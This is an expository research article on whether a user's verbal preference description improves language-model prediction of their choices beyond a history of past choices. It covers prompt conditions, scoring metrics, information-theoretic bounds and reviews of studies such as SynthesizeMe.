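# Does a verbal preference description add to a preference history? Experiments with description-only, history-only and combined conditions

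## The question and the four conditions that test it

Preference prediction means predicting which of several items a particular person will like best. The items may be films, news stories, survey answers or a chatbot's two answers to the same question. The person has already compared or rated some items. A language model, a program that continues a written prompt, then predicts which item the person will choose from a new pair.

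The prompt can contain two kinds of information about the person. A preference history is a record of earlier choices, rankings or ratings and the items they concern. A description is a text about what the person values in general ("likes short answers, distrusts jargon") that lists none of the individual choices. Often one language model, the writer, reads the history and writes the description, and a second model, the predictor, forecasts the new choice. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) call these models the encoder and the decoder in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. Their encoder turns a person's past ratings into a bulleted list of values, and their decoder predicts that person's other ratings from the list.

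The question is whether a predictor that already has the history forecasts any better when it gets the description as well.

### Why keep a description when the history is there

People want descriptions mostly for reasons other than accuracy. A description that summarizes a person's history draws on no other information about them, but it is short enough to read, and the person can delete a sentence that is wrong. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with collaborative filtering, the common method of recommending what people with similar ratings liked. With that method, a user would have to alter many past entries before the recommendations changed much.

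Text summaries can also transfer between domains. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write summaries of people's preferences, then used summaries from one domain to predict choices in another. With summaries based on choices among dialogue answers, a predictor picked the right news story out of two 74.9% of the time. With summaries based on news clicks, it picked the right dialogue answer 51.1% of the time, which is about chance. The cross-domain users were also partly artificial, because Liu and colleagues had to assemble them from existing datasets.

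There is less evidence that people can usefully correct a description. Radlinski and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, recall that users of early information filters could edit their profiles but did not improve the results by doing so, perhaps because the profiles consisted of keywords. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, rebuilt the system of Ramos and colleagues and replaced a profile describing a love of romantic comedies with one describing a love of crime stories. Predicted ratings for 330 films rose by 0.07 on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ detectably between romance, action and crime films. The share of crime films in the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%. Mamie and van den Bergh attribute the weak response to the training objective. The model had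 learned only from films its users had picked, so its training data contained no mismatches between person and film.

Replacing a preference history with a description can lower or raise prediction accuracy, depending on the task. Using the same predictor, Liu and colleagues got 88.6% accuracy on pairs of films from the raw history and 75.8% from their summary of it. On pairs of chatbot answers that differed in style, the raw history gave 42.3%, which is worse than guessing, and the summary gave 86.3%. These figures help a designer who must choose one input, but a designer who plans to keep the history needs an experiment that tests whether adding a description to it improves prediction.

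### Four prompts for one person

Take an invented user, Nora, who now and then gets two answers from a chatbot and marks the one she prefers. In the no-information condition the predictor sees a test case and nothing about her:

> A person asked a chatbot whether the city should make its buses free, received two answers and preferred one. Answer A: "Yes. Free buses get people out of their cars, and fares cover only part of the cost anyway." Answer B: "Free fares tend to bring more riders, though some of them would otherwise have walked. Critics would spend the money on more frequent buses. It depends on what you want the buses to do." Give the probability that the person preferred answer A.

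The description-only condition puts a general statement in front of the same test case:

> This is what the person values in an answer: short, direct replies that open with the recommendation. The person has little patience for background. [Test case as above.]

The history-only condition puts earlier choices there instead:

> These are three earlier choices by the same person. On getting red wine out of a cotton shirt, the person preferred three numbered steps to a page on why wine stains. On weekend train tickets, the person preferred one sentence naming the cheapest to a comparison of five fares. On cancelling a phone contract, the person preferred "Yes, within 14 days, in writing" to an account of the law. [Test case as above.]

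The combined condition has both:

> This is what the person values in an answer: short, direct replies that open with the recommendation. The person has little patience for background. These are three earlier choices by the same person. [The three choices, then the test case, as above.]

A real history would include each question and both answers in full, so it is usually much longer than the description, and this difference in length needs a separate control.

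Published prompts follow the same plan. The description-only prompt in *Descriptive History Representations* (2025) opens with a profile, lists six items that the user has not rated and asks the model to order one pair after another. The history-only prompt in *EpiPersona* (2026) lists earlier conversations, each with two completions and the user's choice, and then the new pair. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (Sanner, Balog and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts of only a few sentences. Its combined prompt contains the person's paragraph describing the films they like, the titles of five such films, and the words "Then I would also like". The model then scores each candidate title.

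Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, ran all four conditions on people's choices between chatbot answers. Their prompts isolate the effect of the information a little less well than Nora's, because the instruction changes too. They invite the model to speculate about the person's tastes when they give it no information, but tell it to act as a personalised model of this user when they give it a description.

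### Three ways to score a prediction

Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons that the predictor gets right. If it picks Nora's preferred answer in 62 of 100 comparisons, its accuracy is 62%. Random guessing would average 50%.

Log loss takes the predictor's confidence into account. For N test cases it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

where p_i is the probability that the predictor gave to the true answer in case i. A probability of 0.8 on the answer Nora chose costs 0.22, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.2 costs 1.61. Lower is better.

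Rank correlation is for people who put more than two items in order. Spearman's version, for n items, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where d is the gap between an item's true rank and its predicted rank. If the predictor swaps Nora's top two answers out of four and gets the rest right, the squared gaps sum to 2 and ρ is 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1.

Accuracy and log loss can lead to different conclusions, which matters when the effect under study is small. Suppose a description raises the predictor's probability for the correct answer from 0.55 to 0.75. Accuracy doesn't change, because the predictor was already right, but the loss on that case falls from 0.60 to 0.29. Sorensen and colleagues found a similar discrepancy when they tested predictors without training them for the task. Models further trained to follow instructions had higher accuracy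 on five of six datasets, but base models had lower loss on four, because their probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies.

### What each comparison measures

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Description-only minus no-information | Whether the description predicts anything |
| History-only minus no-information | Whether the history predicts anything |
| Description-only minus history-only | The gain or loss from replacing the history |
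| Combined minus history-only | The added value of the description |
| Combined minus description-only | What the history still contributes once the description is there |

The no-information condition shows how well a recommender can score without knowing anything about the user. Mamie and van den Bergh gave one version of their film recommender up to five other people's reviews of the film in question, and nothing about the user. It ordered the films slightly better (0.934 on nDCG, a ranking score with a maximum of 1) than the version with the user's profile (0.929) or the version with the user's own reviews (0.926), though its predicted ratings were less accurate. Without this condition, a reader might have credited the 0.929 to the profile.

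Several studies stop at the third row. The main comparisons in Sorensen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Mamie and van den Bergh test a description against a history but leave out the combination, so they cannot show whether the description adds anything. Suppose the history alone gets 62 of Nora's 100 test cases right and the description alone gets 60. Those 60 may all be among the 62, in which case the description gets none of the history's 38 misses right. But the scores would be the same if the description were right on all 38 misses and on only 22 of the cases the history got right.

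An input that gives lower accuracy than another can still help when the two are combined. Sorensen and colleagues found this on OpinionQA, a set of US survey answers. A person's demographic data gave 61.0% accuracy, a value profile gave 60.3%, and the two together gave 62.4%. The profile came from the person's other survey answers, which the demographic data did not contain. Showing up to 32 of those answers directly gave 62.3%. These numbers don't show how accurate the answers and the profile would have been together.

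A result in which the description beats the history is just as hard to interpret. In Liu and colleagues' style task, the predictor scored 42.3% with the history, and the writer worked from that same history. The summary cannot have contained choices that were missing from the history, so the predictor must have used the history poorly. With both, it might have scored higher than with the summary alone, or the raw history might have lowered its score again.

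The test is therefore the comparison in the fourth row, and its two conditions have to use the same test cases. Suppose there are 500 cases: both conditions are right on 290, both are wrong on 170, only the combined condition is right on 25, and only the history condition is right on 15. The description then adds 10 correct cases, or two percentage points, and that gain depends entirely on the 40 cases where the conditions differ. If each condition used a separate sample of people, sampling error would hide a gain of that size. For example, the accuracies that Ryan and colleagues report for choices on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, have margins of error of about four points either way.

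The two prompts should also contain the same history. Ryan and colleagues select the most useful earlier choices for each prompt, taking the description into account in the combined condition but not in the history-only condition. The two prompts may therefore show different choices, which could explain some of any difference in results. Any extra text may also shift a prediction, so careful experiments also test a mismatched description, one that belongs to somebody else.

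### Derived and stated descriptions

The description in Nora's prompts is a derived description. A writer could have produced it from her three choices, which all concern practical errands, so it is as narrow as they are. It points to answer A. Now suppose that Nora chose B, and that when she signed up she had written, "Keep it short when I need to get something done. On politics, show me both sides." That is a stated description, in her own words and independent of the recorded choices. It points to B, which nothing in her history suggests.

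A gain in the combined condition means different things for derived and stated descriptions. If a derived description raises the score, the predictor already had the evidence about Nora in the prompt and failed to use it. The description's writer drew some of the inferences for it, perhaps using general knowledge of how tastes go together, and a stronger predictor might not need the help. If a stated description raises the score, the more likely reason is that Nora knows something about herself that three choices do not reveal. A tie is expected when a derived description is added for a predictor that already uses histories well. With a stated description, a tie may mean that Nora's description repeated what her history showed, that it was too vague to use, or that she does not choose the way she says she does. Sanner and colleagues worry about the last possibility and mention people who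 subscribe to one kind of podcast and listen to another.

Derived descriptions also depend on which model writes them. Ryan and colleagues print what ten models wrote about one user in PRISM, a dataset of conversations and ratings from people around the world. Llama 3.1 8B wrote that the user puts usefulness above "elaborate or overly detailed responses", while Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the user "likely appreciates detailed and practical information". Sorensen and colleagues, whose prompt tells the model that it may speculate, warn that several sets of values can fit the same ratings and that the model may choose one arbitrarily.

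PRISM allows a rough check on how far the two kinds of description agree, because its users write a sentence or two about what they want from a language model before they start. Ryan and colleagues had another model judge whether derived descriptions matched these statements. It judged that descriptions by the 70B writer matched the same person's statement in 56.1% of cases, not much above the 46 to 47% for a random person's statement.

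A sharp distinction between a description and a history isn't always possible. Sanner and colleagues asked people to describe their taste in films before naming five favourites, and again with those favourites on the screen, so the second description is partly a summary of the history. They wanted the descriptions and the films to agree as closely as possible, which makes the comparison fair but probably also makes it harder for either one to add much to the other.

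## What a description can add in theory

A derived description, which a writer produces from the history alone, contains no information about the next choice that the history lacks. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which states that processing a signal cannot increase the information in it about anything else. But the theorem concerns a perfect predictor, and language models are imperfect, so a derived description can still help them. A stated description can help any predictor.

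### Why a derived description contains nothing new

Let X be the test case (the question and the two answers), C the history, D the description and Y the person's choice. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another on average. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The quantity of interest is I(Y; D | X, C), the reduction in uncertainty about the choice when a predictor that already has the test case and the history also gets the description.

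A language model picks its words partly at random. But if the writer read only the history, its chance of producing a particular description d depends on the history c and on nothing else about the person. So p(d | x, c, y) = p(d | c), whichever answer the person goes on to choose. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(y\mid x,c,d)=p(y\mid x,c)\,\frac{p(d\mid x,c,y)}{p(d\mid x,c)}=p(y\mid x,c)\,\frac{p(d\mid c)}{p(d\mid c)}=p(y\mid x,c).$$

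Each answer has the same probability with the description as without it. The mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio between those two probabilities. The ratio is always 1, so the mutual information is 0.

The writer's general knowledge does not change this. That knowledge may include the fact that people who dislike background also tend to dislike hedging, but a perfect predictor already has all such facts about people in general.

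The proof fails if the writer had evidence about the person that the predictor doesn't get. This happens easily in practice. The writer may read whole conversations while the predictor sees only which answers won, or it may read fifty choices when only five fit in the predictor's prompt. A developer may generate ten descriptions of each person and keep the one that best predicts a separate set of validation choices. That selection can pass on up to log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits about the validation choices, although the writer never read them. The leak is worst when the writer has seen test cases with the person's answers, in its prompt or training data. Even test questions without the answers can leak something, because in many chatbot datasets the person wrote the questions. A gain in such an experiment may be real, but it may come from the extra evidence, which might have helped the predictor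 as much if given to it directly.

The theorem doesn't cover stated descriptions. Nora's sentence about politics and her next choice both come from her tastes, so they can be related in ways that her recorded choices don't capture. A description can remove at most the uncertainty that remains after the best possible prediction from the history. If that prediction has 90% confidence for each choice, the limit is 0.47 bits per choice. The same applies when people write their description with their favourite films on the screen, as some did for Sanner and colleagues, because they also know things about themselves that aren't in the history.

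### Usable information

Mutual information doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't.

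Their alternative starts from a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules available to the predictor. For a neural network, this could be everything the network can compute under any setting of its weights. The uncertainty about Y given an input is then the lowest average log loss that any rule f in the family achieves:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right].$$

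Usable information, or V-information, is the drop in this loss when the predictor gets the input instead of an empty one:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

If the family contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data processing inequality no longer holds. For a family of ordinary language-processing programs, the encrypted message has almost no usable information and the decrypted one has plenty, although decryption adds nothing to the message. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Checklist* that any feature computed from a text likewise creates no new information but can make existing information more usable.

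*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more striking case, the game-playing program AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength without any human games, using only the rules and a learning algorithm. By classical measures of information, it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the algorithm take little space to write down. Finzi and colleagues conclude that a sensible measure of information has to depend on the observer's computing power. A derived description is a much simpler example, since it consists of a few sentences that the predictor could in principle have worked out for itself.

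Measuring what a description adds also requires a version of usable information with a baseline, because the predictor already has the history. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) provided one in *Conditional probing*, which studied what a language model's layers contain about grammar beyond the words themselves. Earlier work had often scored a layer and the plain word representations separately, then subtracted one score from the other. Hewitt and colleagues instead compared a classifier trained on the word representations with one trained on the word representations plus the layer. For parts of speech in a model called ELMo, subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer above the words and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The second layer had scored lower under subtraction because it lacked information that the words already supplied.

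For preference prediction, the history takes the place of the words and the description takes the place of the layer:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(D\to Y\mid X,C)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X,C)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X,C,D).$$

The added value of the description, in bits saved per choice, is the log loss with the test case and the history minus the log loss with the test case, the history and the description. Sorensen and colleagues use a related measure whose baseline is the test case alone. By that measure, their value profiles preserve over 70% of the usable information in the ratings.

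### How a derived description can save half a bit

Suppose Nora wants either the shorter answer or the answer that opens with a recommendation, and that these two criteria are equally common among users. She follows her criterion in 90% of choices and departs from it unpredictably in the other 10%. The two criteria favour different answers in every test case.

Her history has grown to thirty choices. In twenty of them, the shorter answer also opened with the recommendation, so those choices don't distinguish the two criteria. In the other ten, the criteria conflicted, and Nora chose the answer that opened with the recommendation in nine of them. Each of those nine choices is nine times as likely under the recommendation criterion as under the length criterion, and the tenth is one-ninth as likely. The odds for the recommendation criterion are therefore 9⁸, or about 43 million to one.

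A perfect predictor does this sum and gets 90% of the test cases right. A weaker predictor notices only a vague tendency. Say that it leans towards the right criterion for 62.5% of users and towards the wrong one for 37.5%. It is then right in 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 60% of cases, and if it is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right, it gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.6. Its log loss is

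$$-0.6\log_2 0.6-0.4\log_2 0.4=0.971\text{ bits}.$$

Now a better writer reads the same thirty choices, finds the ten that matter and writes: "This person wants the recommendation first, even if the answer is longer." With that sentence in the prompt, the weaker predictor can give the right answer a probability of 0.9 on average-behaved cases like these, and its loss falls to

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1=0.469\text{ bits}.$$

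| Predictor | History only | History and derived description | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.971 | 0.469 | 0.502 |
| Perfect | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

(In natural logarithms, the losses are 0.67 and 0.33.) The description contains nothing new, but it still reduces the weaker predictor's loss by half a bit per choice. The remaining 0.469 bits come from Nora's inconsistency.

There is some evidence that real predictors resemble the weaker one. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a benchmark in which users only hint at their preferences over a long interaction, OpenAI's GPT-5 models reached 40 to 55% accuracy, though newer models may infer more.

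A description can help even if its writer is not the stronger model. If one model both writes the description and makes the predictions, the writing step lets it analyze the history before it sees a particular pair of answers. A predictor that reasons in writing before it predicts could do the same analysis in the history-only condition, which might remove much of the description's advantage.

The gain from a derived description is largest for a predictor that can apply a criterion but has trouble finding it. A predictor too weak to apply the sentence about recommendations gains nothing from it, and neither does a perfect one, so the gain does not shrink steadily as predictors improve.

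### When added text makes predictions worse

The theory assumes that a predictor can always disregard extra information. Xu and colleagues call this assumption about the predictive family optional ignorance, and Hewitt and colleagues extend it to several inputs. For every rule that uses the history and some fixed description, the family must contain another that makes the same predictions whatever the description is. The best rule for the combined condition is then at least as good as the best rule for the history alone, so the usable information in the description can't be negative.

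Hewitt and colleagues also give an example where the assumption fails. If a network's first layer is random and frozen, it mixes the inputs before they reach the trainable layers, which may then be unable to ignore one input.

A prompted language model with fixed weights has even less freedom, because it amounts to a single rule, and adding a useless sentence to the prompt can change its predictions. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a study of preferences and personality traits, the small model Llama 3 8B predicted 33.75% of users' choices correctly without any information about their preferences, and 88.75% with statements of preferences that reflected the relevant trait. Adding two unrelated statements to those lowered its accuracy to 61.75%, whereas a predictor able to ignore them would have stayed at 88.75%.

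A longer prompt may also hurt performance, although researchers disagree about how much. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of two models fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 tokens of filler in the prompt, even though masking prevented the models from attending to the filler. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) objects that masking leaves gaps of a kind that never occur in training. In its own test at 32,000 tokens, masked filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it.

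A wrong description is more likely to cause trouble than a long one. Suppose that the writer in Nora's example names the wrong criterion for one user in four, and that the predictor treats every description as correct and gives the favoured answer a probability of 0.9. Its accuracy rises from 60% with the history alone to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. But its log loss also rises, from 0.971 to 1.10 bits, because it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.1 whenever it is wrong. A predictor trained on many such users would learn to assign a probability of 0.7 instead, which lowers the loss to 0.88 bits.

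Training is thus the standard way to estimate usable information. According to *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021), most neural networks meet the definition of a predictive family if training can change all their weights. Researchers train one copy of the model with the input and another without it, then compare their losses on cases that neither has seen. To measure what descriptions add, one copy would train on histories alone and the other on histories plus descriptions.

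*Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) approximates this with less compute and without changing the model's weights. It replaces the two trained copies with two prompts, one containing solved examples with their inputs and the other containing the same answers with the inputs left blank. Solved examples from other users might teach a predictor how much to rely on a description, which a bare instruction doesn't do, but they can't guarantee that it will ignore a useless description.

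A description can worsen even a trained predictor's predictions in some individual cases. In the half-bit example, it worsens them by 2 to 2.6 bits whenever Nora departs from her criterion, but the gains on the other 90% of cases outweigh this. Ethayarajh and colleagues likewise find negative values for single cases, some of which are mislabelled. The estimated average can also fall slightly below zero when the true value is zero, because the data are finite, so Zhang and colleagues treat anything under 0.01 bits as zero. A clearly negative average from a trained model suggests a fault in the training, such as overfitting. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, overfitting sharply lowered the estimates when accuracy had barely changed.

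### When the history cannot separate two criteria

In each of Nora's original three choices, about the wine stain, the train tickets and the phone contract, the answer she preferred was shorter and also went straight to the recommendation. Both criteria explain these choices equally well. If one answer in a test case is shorter but only the other goes straight to the recommendation, a perfect predictor therefore has to give each a probability of 0.5, and its loss is 1 bit.

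A writer is in the same position. It can mention both criteria, which doesn't help, or it can guess. If it guesses and the predictor assigns the guess a probability of 0.9, the loss rises to 1.74 bits, because the guess is wrong for half of all users. A stronger writer would do no better. But if Nora herself writes that she wants the recommendation first and doesn't mind length, the loss falls to 0.469 bits. The saving of 0.531 bits comes from new information, which would also help a perfect predictor.

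Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A robot arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and in the training comparisons for this task the larger cube was always red. A model trained on these comparisons could score almost perfectly by using colour. When the researchers swapped the colours, the model ranked the right action higher in 54% of pairs. Training on a second task, in which the larger cube was blue, raised this to 60%. With the reason "the cube is larger" attached to the comparisons, their method reached 82%.

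A simpler way of using the same reasons scored only 62%, so having the information was not enough. The experiment also favours descriptions more than real life would, because a program generated the choices and the reasons, and every reason was true. An ordinary test would not have revealed the benefit, because all these methods scored at least 94% while the colours stayed as they were in training. Likewise, if the shorter answer opens with the recommendation in every test case too, it makes no difference which criterion Nora follows.

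Several sets of values can often explain the same observed behaviour, as Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) point out in *How to talk so AI will learn*. Their formal model shows why statements help. In it, a teacher knows the weight of each of six mushroom features, such as being blue, and a mushroom's value is the sum of the weights of its features. The teacher can tell a learner which mushroom to pick, or can state the weight of one feature, for example that blue is worth −2. The learner then discards every set of weights that is inconsistent with what the teacher said. If each feature has five possible weights, stating one of them rules out four fifths of the possible sets.

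In their simulations, telling the learner what to pick worked better than stating a weight when the learner had only one choice to make, but worse when it had many. A stated weight also applies to mushrooms the learner has never seen, including poisonous ones that nobody would pick as a demonstration. The model assumes that the teacher knows the weights and reports them truthfully, but Nora may be mistaken about what she likes.

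How much a stated description adds also depends on how much it overlaps with the history. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of personalized dialogue, found that personalization helped less once the conversation had revealed a good deal about the user. It attributes this to a partial overlap between the user's profile and the conversation. If the history is long and varied, even an accurate description may add little.

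Conversely, a history can make a vague description useful. *Masked IRL* (2025), which teaches robots from demonstrations and verbal commands, uses the demonstrations to clarify ambiguous commands. Suppose Nora writes only, "I like the same kind of answer on politics as on everything else." This sentence alone predicts nothing, and her choices about errands alone may not show what she wants from an answer about free buses, but the two together do. A description that scores no better than chance in the description-only condition can therefore improve predictions in the combined condition.

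## Prompted models given descriptions written from the history

The simplest way to test a derived description is to put it in the prompt of a model whose weights stay fixed. Ryan and colleagues did this to predict choices between chatbot answers. Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, used the method to predict ratings of films, recipes and books. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, used it to write emails and summaries in a user's own style. All three studies included a combined condition. In most of the choice and rating tests, adding the description to the history produced no measurable improvement or made the predictions worse. The clearest gains were for a mid-sized model on Chatbot Arena and in the email tests.

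### How SynthesizeMe writes a description

SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, has three steps. First, the program gives a model one of the user's earlier questions and its two answers, but not the user's choice. The model writes out its reasoning about which answer the user might prefer, then picks one. If the pick is wrong, the program discards the reasoning. The program makes ten attempts, each with a random subset of the user's earlier choices, and keeps the choices and reasoning that best predict a few held-out validation choices. Next, the model uses these to write the description, which Ryan and colleagues call a persona. Finally, the program repeats the first step with the persona in the prompt and keeps the best of the ten resulting sets of worked examples, or demos.

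The first step may make the descriptions more generic. The model has no information about the user at that point, so the choices it predicts correctly will often be ones that most people would have made. The choices that set a user apart are more likely to be removed before the model writes the persona. Llama 3.2 3B described one PRISM user as someone who "values helpful and informative responses", which is true of nearly everybody.

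The instruction for writing personas also has problems. An automatic optimizer rewrote it for each Llama model, using PRISM users outside the test set. The 8B version has the writer imagine being a detective on a case full of "eerie and surreal events". The 70B version calls for a persona that acknowledges "the user's struggles with pessimism and hopelessness" and reflects a taste for contemporary approaches. These traits presumably came from a few users in the optimizer's sample, but the instruction is used for everyone. Gemini 2.5 Pro's persona for the same PRISM user mentions "contemporary approaches" and "creating positive change", which echo the 70B instruction and so can't help a predictor tell one user from another.

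### The test data

Ryan and colleagues built their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They kept users with at least five comparisons and had GPT-4o-mini remove questions that left little room for personal taste. They then dropped the remaining pairs for which five language models all agreed on the better answer. That left 1,338 comparisons by 131 Chatbot Arena users and 16,705 by about 720 PRISM users. The last filter removes pairs in which one answer is plainly better, which makes the test hard for a predictor that knows nothing about the user.

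For each test user, the earliest 50% of the conversations supplied the history, the next 20% served for validation, and the last 30% supplied the test cases. The median Chatbot Arena user made only seven comparisons, which leaves one or two for validation. With so few choices, several of the ten attempts will often tie, and the winner may be decided by luck. PRISM users made a median of 22 comparisons, but in only five or six conversations, so many of their choices concern the same topic.

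### What the persona added

Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters each wrote personas and made predictions. Ryan and colleagues call the description-only condition Just Personas, the history-only condition Just Demos and the combined condition Personas + Demos. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows how much the persona added.

| Model and data | No information | Description only | History only | Combined | Added value |
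|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Chatbot Arena | 54.23 | 50.88 | 53.17 | 52.46 | −0.71 |
| 8B, Chatbot Arena | 53.70 | 57.39 | 55.11 | 57.92 | +2.81 |
| 70B, Chatbot Arena | 56.69 | 53.70 | 61.97 | 61.97 | 0.00 |
| 3B, PRISM | 51.65 | 51.12 | 51.70 | 51.52 | −0.18 |
| 8B, PRISM | 52.80 | 53.66 | 54.93 | 53.30 | −1.63 |
| 70B, PRISM | 54.35 | 53.84 | 57.76 | 56.99 | −0.77 |

For the 70B model, the history raised accuracy by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. With the persona alone, accuracy was slightly below the no-information condition on both. Adding the persona to the history made no difference on Chatbot Arena and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on PRISM. Each PRISM score has a margin of error of about 1.25 points, so that drop could be due to chance. The margins on Chatbot Arena are four points, so a real gain of two or three points could have gone undetected.

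Ryan and colleagues also tried a description modelled on ChatGPT's memory feature. After each earlier conversation, a model wrote one to five insights about the user, and the predictor received the whole list. With the 70B model, the list scored 57.57% on Chatbot Arena, almost four points more than the persona, and 54.20% on PRISM. They did not test the list together with the demos.

The 8B model benefited most from descriptions. On Chatbot Arena, its persona alone beat its history alone, and the combination did slightly better than either. The improvement was larger when the 8B model wrote its personas with the instruction tuned for the 70B model. The persona alone then reached 59.15% and the combination 61.62%, which is 6.5 points above the 8B model's history-only score and almost level with the 70B model's. The 8B model still wrote the personas from the same choices, so the gain must have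 come from better use of evidence already in the history, helped by an instruction that contained examples of good personas.

On Chatbot Arena, this is roughly what the theory predicts if the 8B model can apply a criterion but has trouble finding it. The 3B model gained little from any input, and the 70B model seems to have learned enough from the demos alone. But the pattern does not appear on PRISM, where the 8B model lost 1.6 points with its own instruction and gained 0.3 with the borrowed one.

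The evidence for the exception is also weak. The 3B and 8B models ran with both instructions and the 70B model with one, which gives ten comparisons of a combined prompt with a history-only prompt across Chatbot Arena and PRISM. If the two scores in each comparison were independent, the margin on their difference would be about 5.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.8 on PRISM. Only the 6.5-point gain exceeds its margin, and one such result in ten could be due to chance.

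Ryan and colleagues conclude that demos are crucial, and write that the best SynthesizeMe prompt includes them in all six combinations of model and dataset. Their table shows one exception. For the 3B model on PRISM, the best SynthesizeMe prompt was the persona with the borrowed instruction and no demos, at 52.21%. Adding demos lowered this to 52.09%. On Chatbot Arena, the 3B model scored 54.75% with or without demos. The 0.12-point difference on PRISM is too small to be meaningful, but the 3B results don't support the claim. For the same model on PRISM, a prompt containing only the user's demographic data scored 54.95%, more than any SynthesizeMe prompt. The evidence for demos is much stronger at 70B, where removing them from the combined prompt lowered the score by 8.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.2 on PRISM.

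### Why the comparison is not clean

Besides the user's choices, many demos in the history-only prompt contain the reasoning that led the model to the right pick, and this reasoning includes guesses about what the user likes. The demos may therefore already contain much of the information in a persona. A persona might add more to a bare list of choices than to these demos.

Other features of the design favour the combined condition. It uses the validation choices twice, once to select the reasoning behind the persona and once to select the demos, while the history-only condition uses them once. The demos can also differ between the two conditions, which may account for some of the 8B model's gain. A cleaner experiment would hold the choices fixed, remove the reasoning, and vary only whether the prompt contains the persona.

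Ryan and colleagues also ran the whole method on seven models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. It beat the no-information condition in 12 of 14 tests. GPT-4o-mini, for example, rose from 56.07% to 58.90% on PRISM. Both failures were on Chatbot Arena, where Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 68.13% to 66.37%. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google had trained its recent models on the public Chatbot Arena data. These tests lack a history-only condition, so the demos alone could explain the gains.

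The last part of the study tests reward models, which score each answer instead of reasoning about it in words. Ryan and colleagues fine-tuned the three Llama models as reward models on many users' choices. With no information about the individual, the 70B version reached 71.48% accuracy on Chatbot Arena and 63.50% on PRISM, well above the best prompted predictor. Much of what makes these choices predictable must therefore be common to many users. Adding personas changed the 70B model's accuracy to 72.18% and 64.03%, and adding personas with demos changed it to 72.18% and 63.44%. Across all three sizes, adding personas changed accuracy by −1.2 to +0.7 points, well within the margins of error.

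These rows can't show whether a persona adds anything to a history either, because Ryan and colleagues trained no reward model on demos alone. The models' training on personas was also limited. Only 4,169 of the 23,025 Chatbot Arena training entries had one, because most users had made too few choices.

### Descriptions and ratings

Ryu and Yanaka gave each predictor five items that a person had already rated and asked for the person's rating of a sixth. They used 702 test cases for films and 1,000 each for recipes and books. In their first experiment, eight models received the five scores with or without the person's written reviews. The reviews raised the rank correlation between predicted and true ratings in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. For OpenAI's o3 on films, the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.49. Words about a person's preferences can evidently help a prompted model,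 at least when they concern particular items and contain information that the scores lack.

Ryu and Yanaka's second experiment tested general descriptions. They wanted to compare reviews with the kind of self-description that Sanner and colleagues had collected, but they knew of no dataset with both, so they had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B each read a person's five reviews and write a passage of at most 300 characters in that person's voice, beginning "I like". They call this a self-described preference, though it is a derived description in the first person. Each model then predicted the new rating from its own description alone, with the scored items added, or with both the scored items and the reviews added.

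The description alone did clearly worse than the scored reviews. When Llama used Gemma's descriptions instead of its own, its description-only predictions improved slightly but were still worse than those from the scored reviews. Adding the description to the scored reviews improved predictions only for Gemma on films and worsened them in the other five combinations of model and dataset. Ryu and Yanaka plot these results without printing the numbers, so the sizes of the losses are uncertain.

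In the condition with scores but no reviews, the description's writer had read the reviews and the predictor had not, so a gain could come from that extra evidence.

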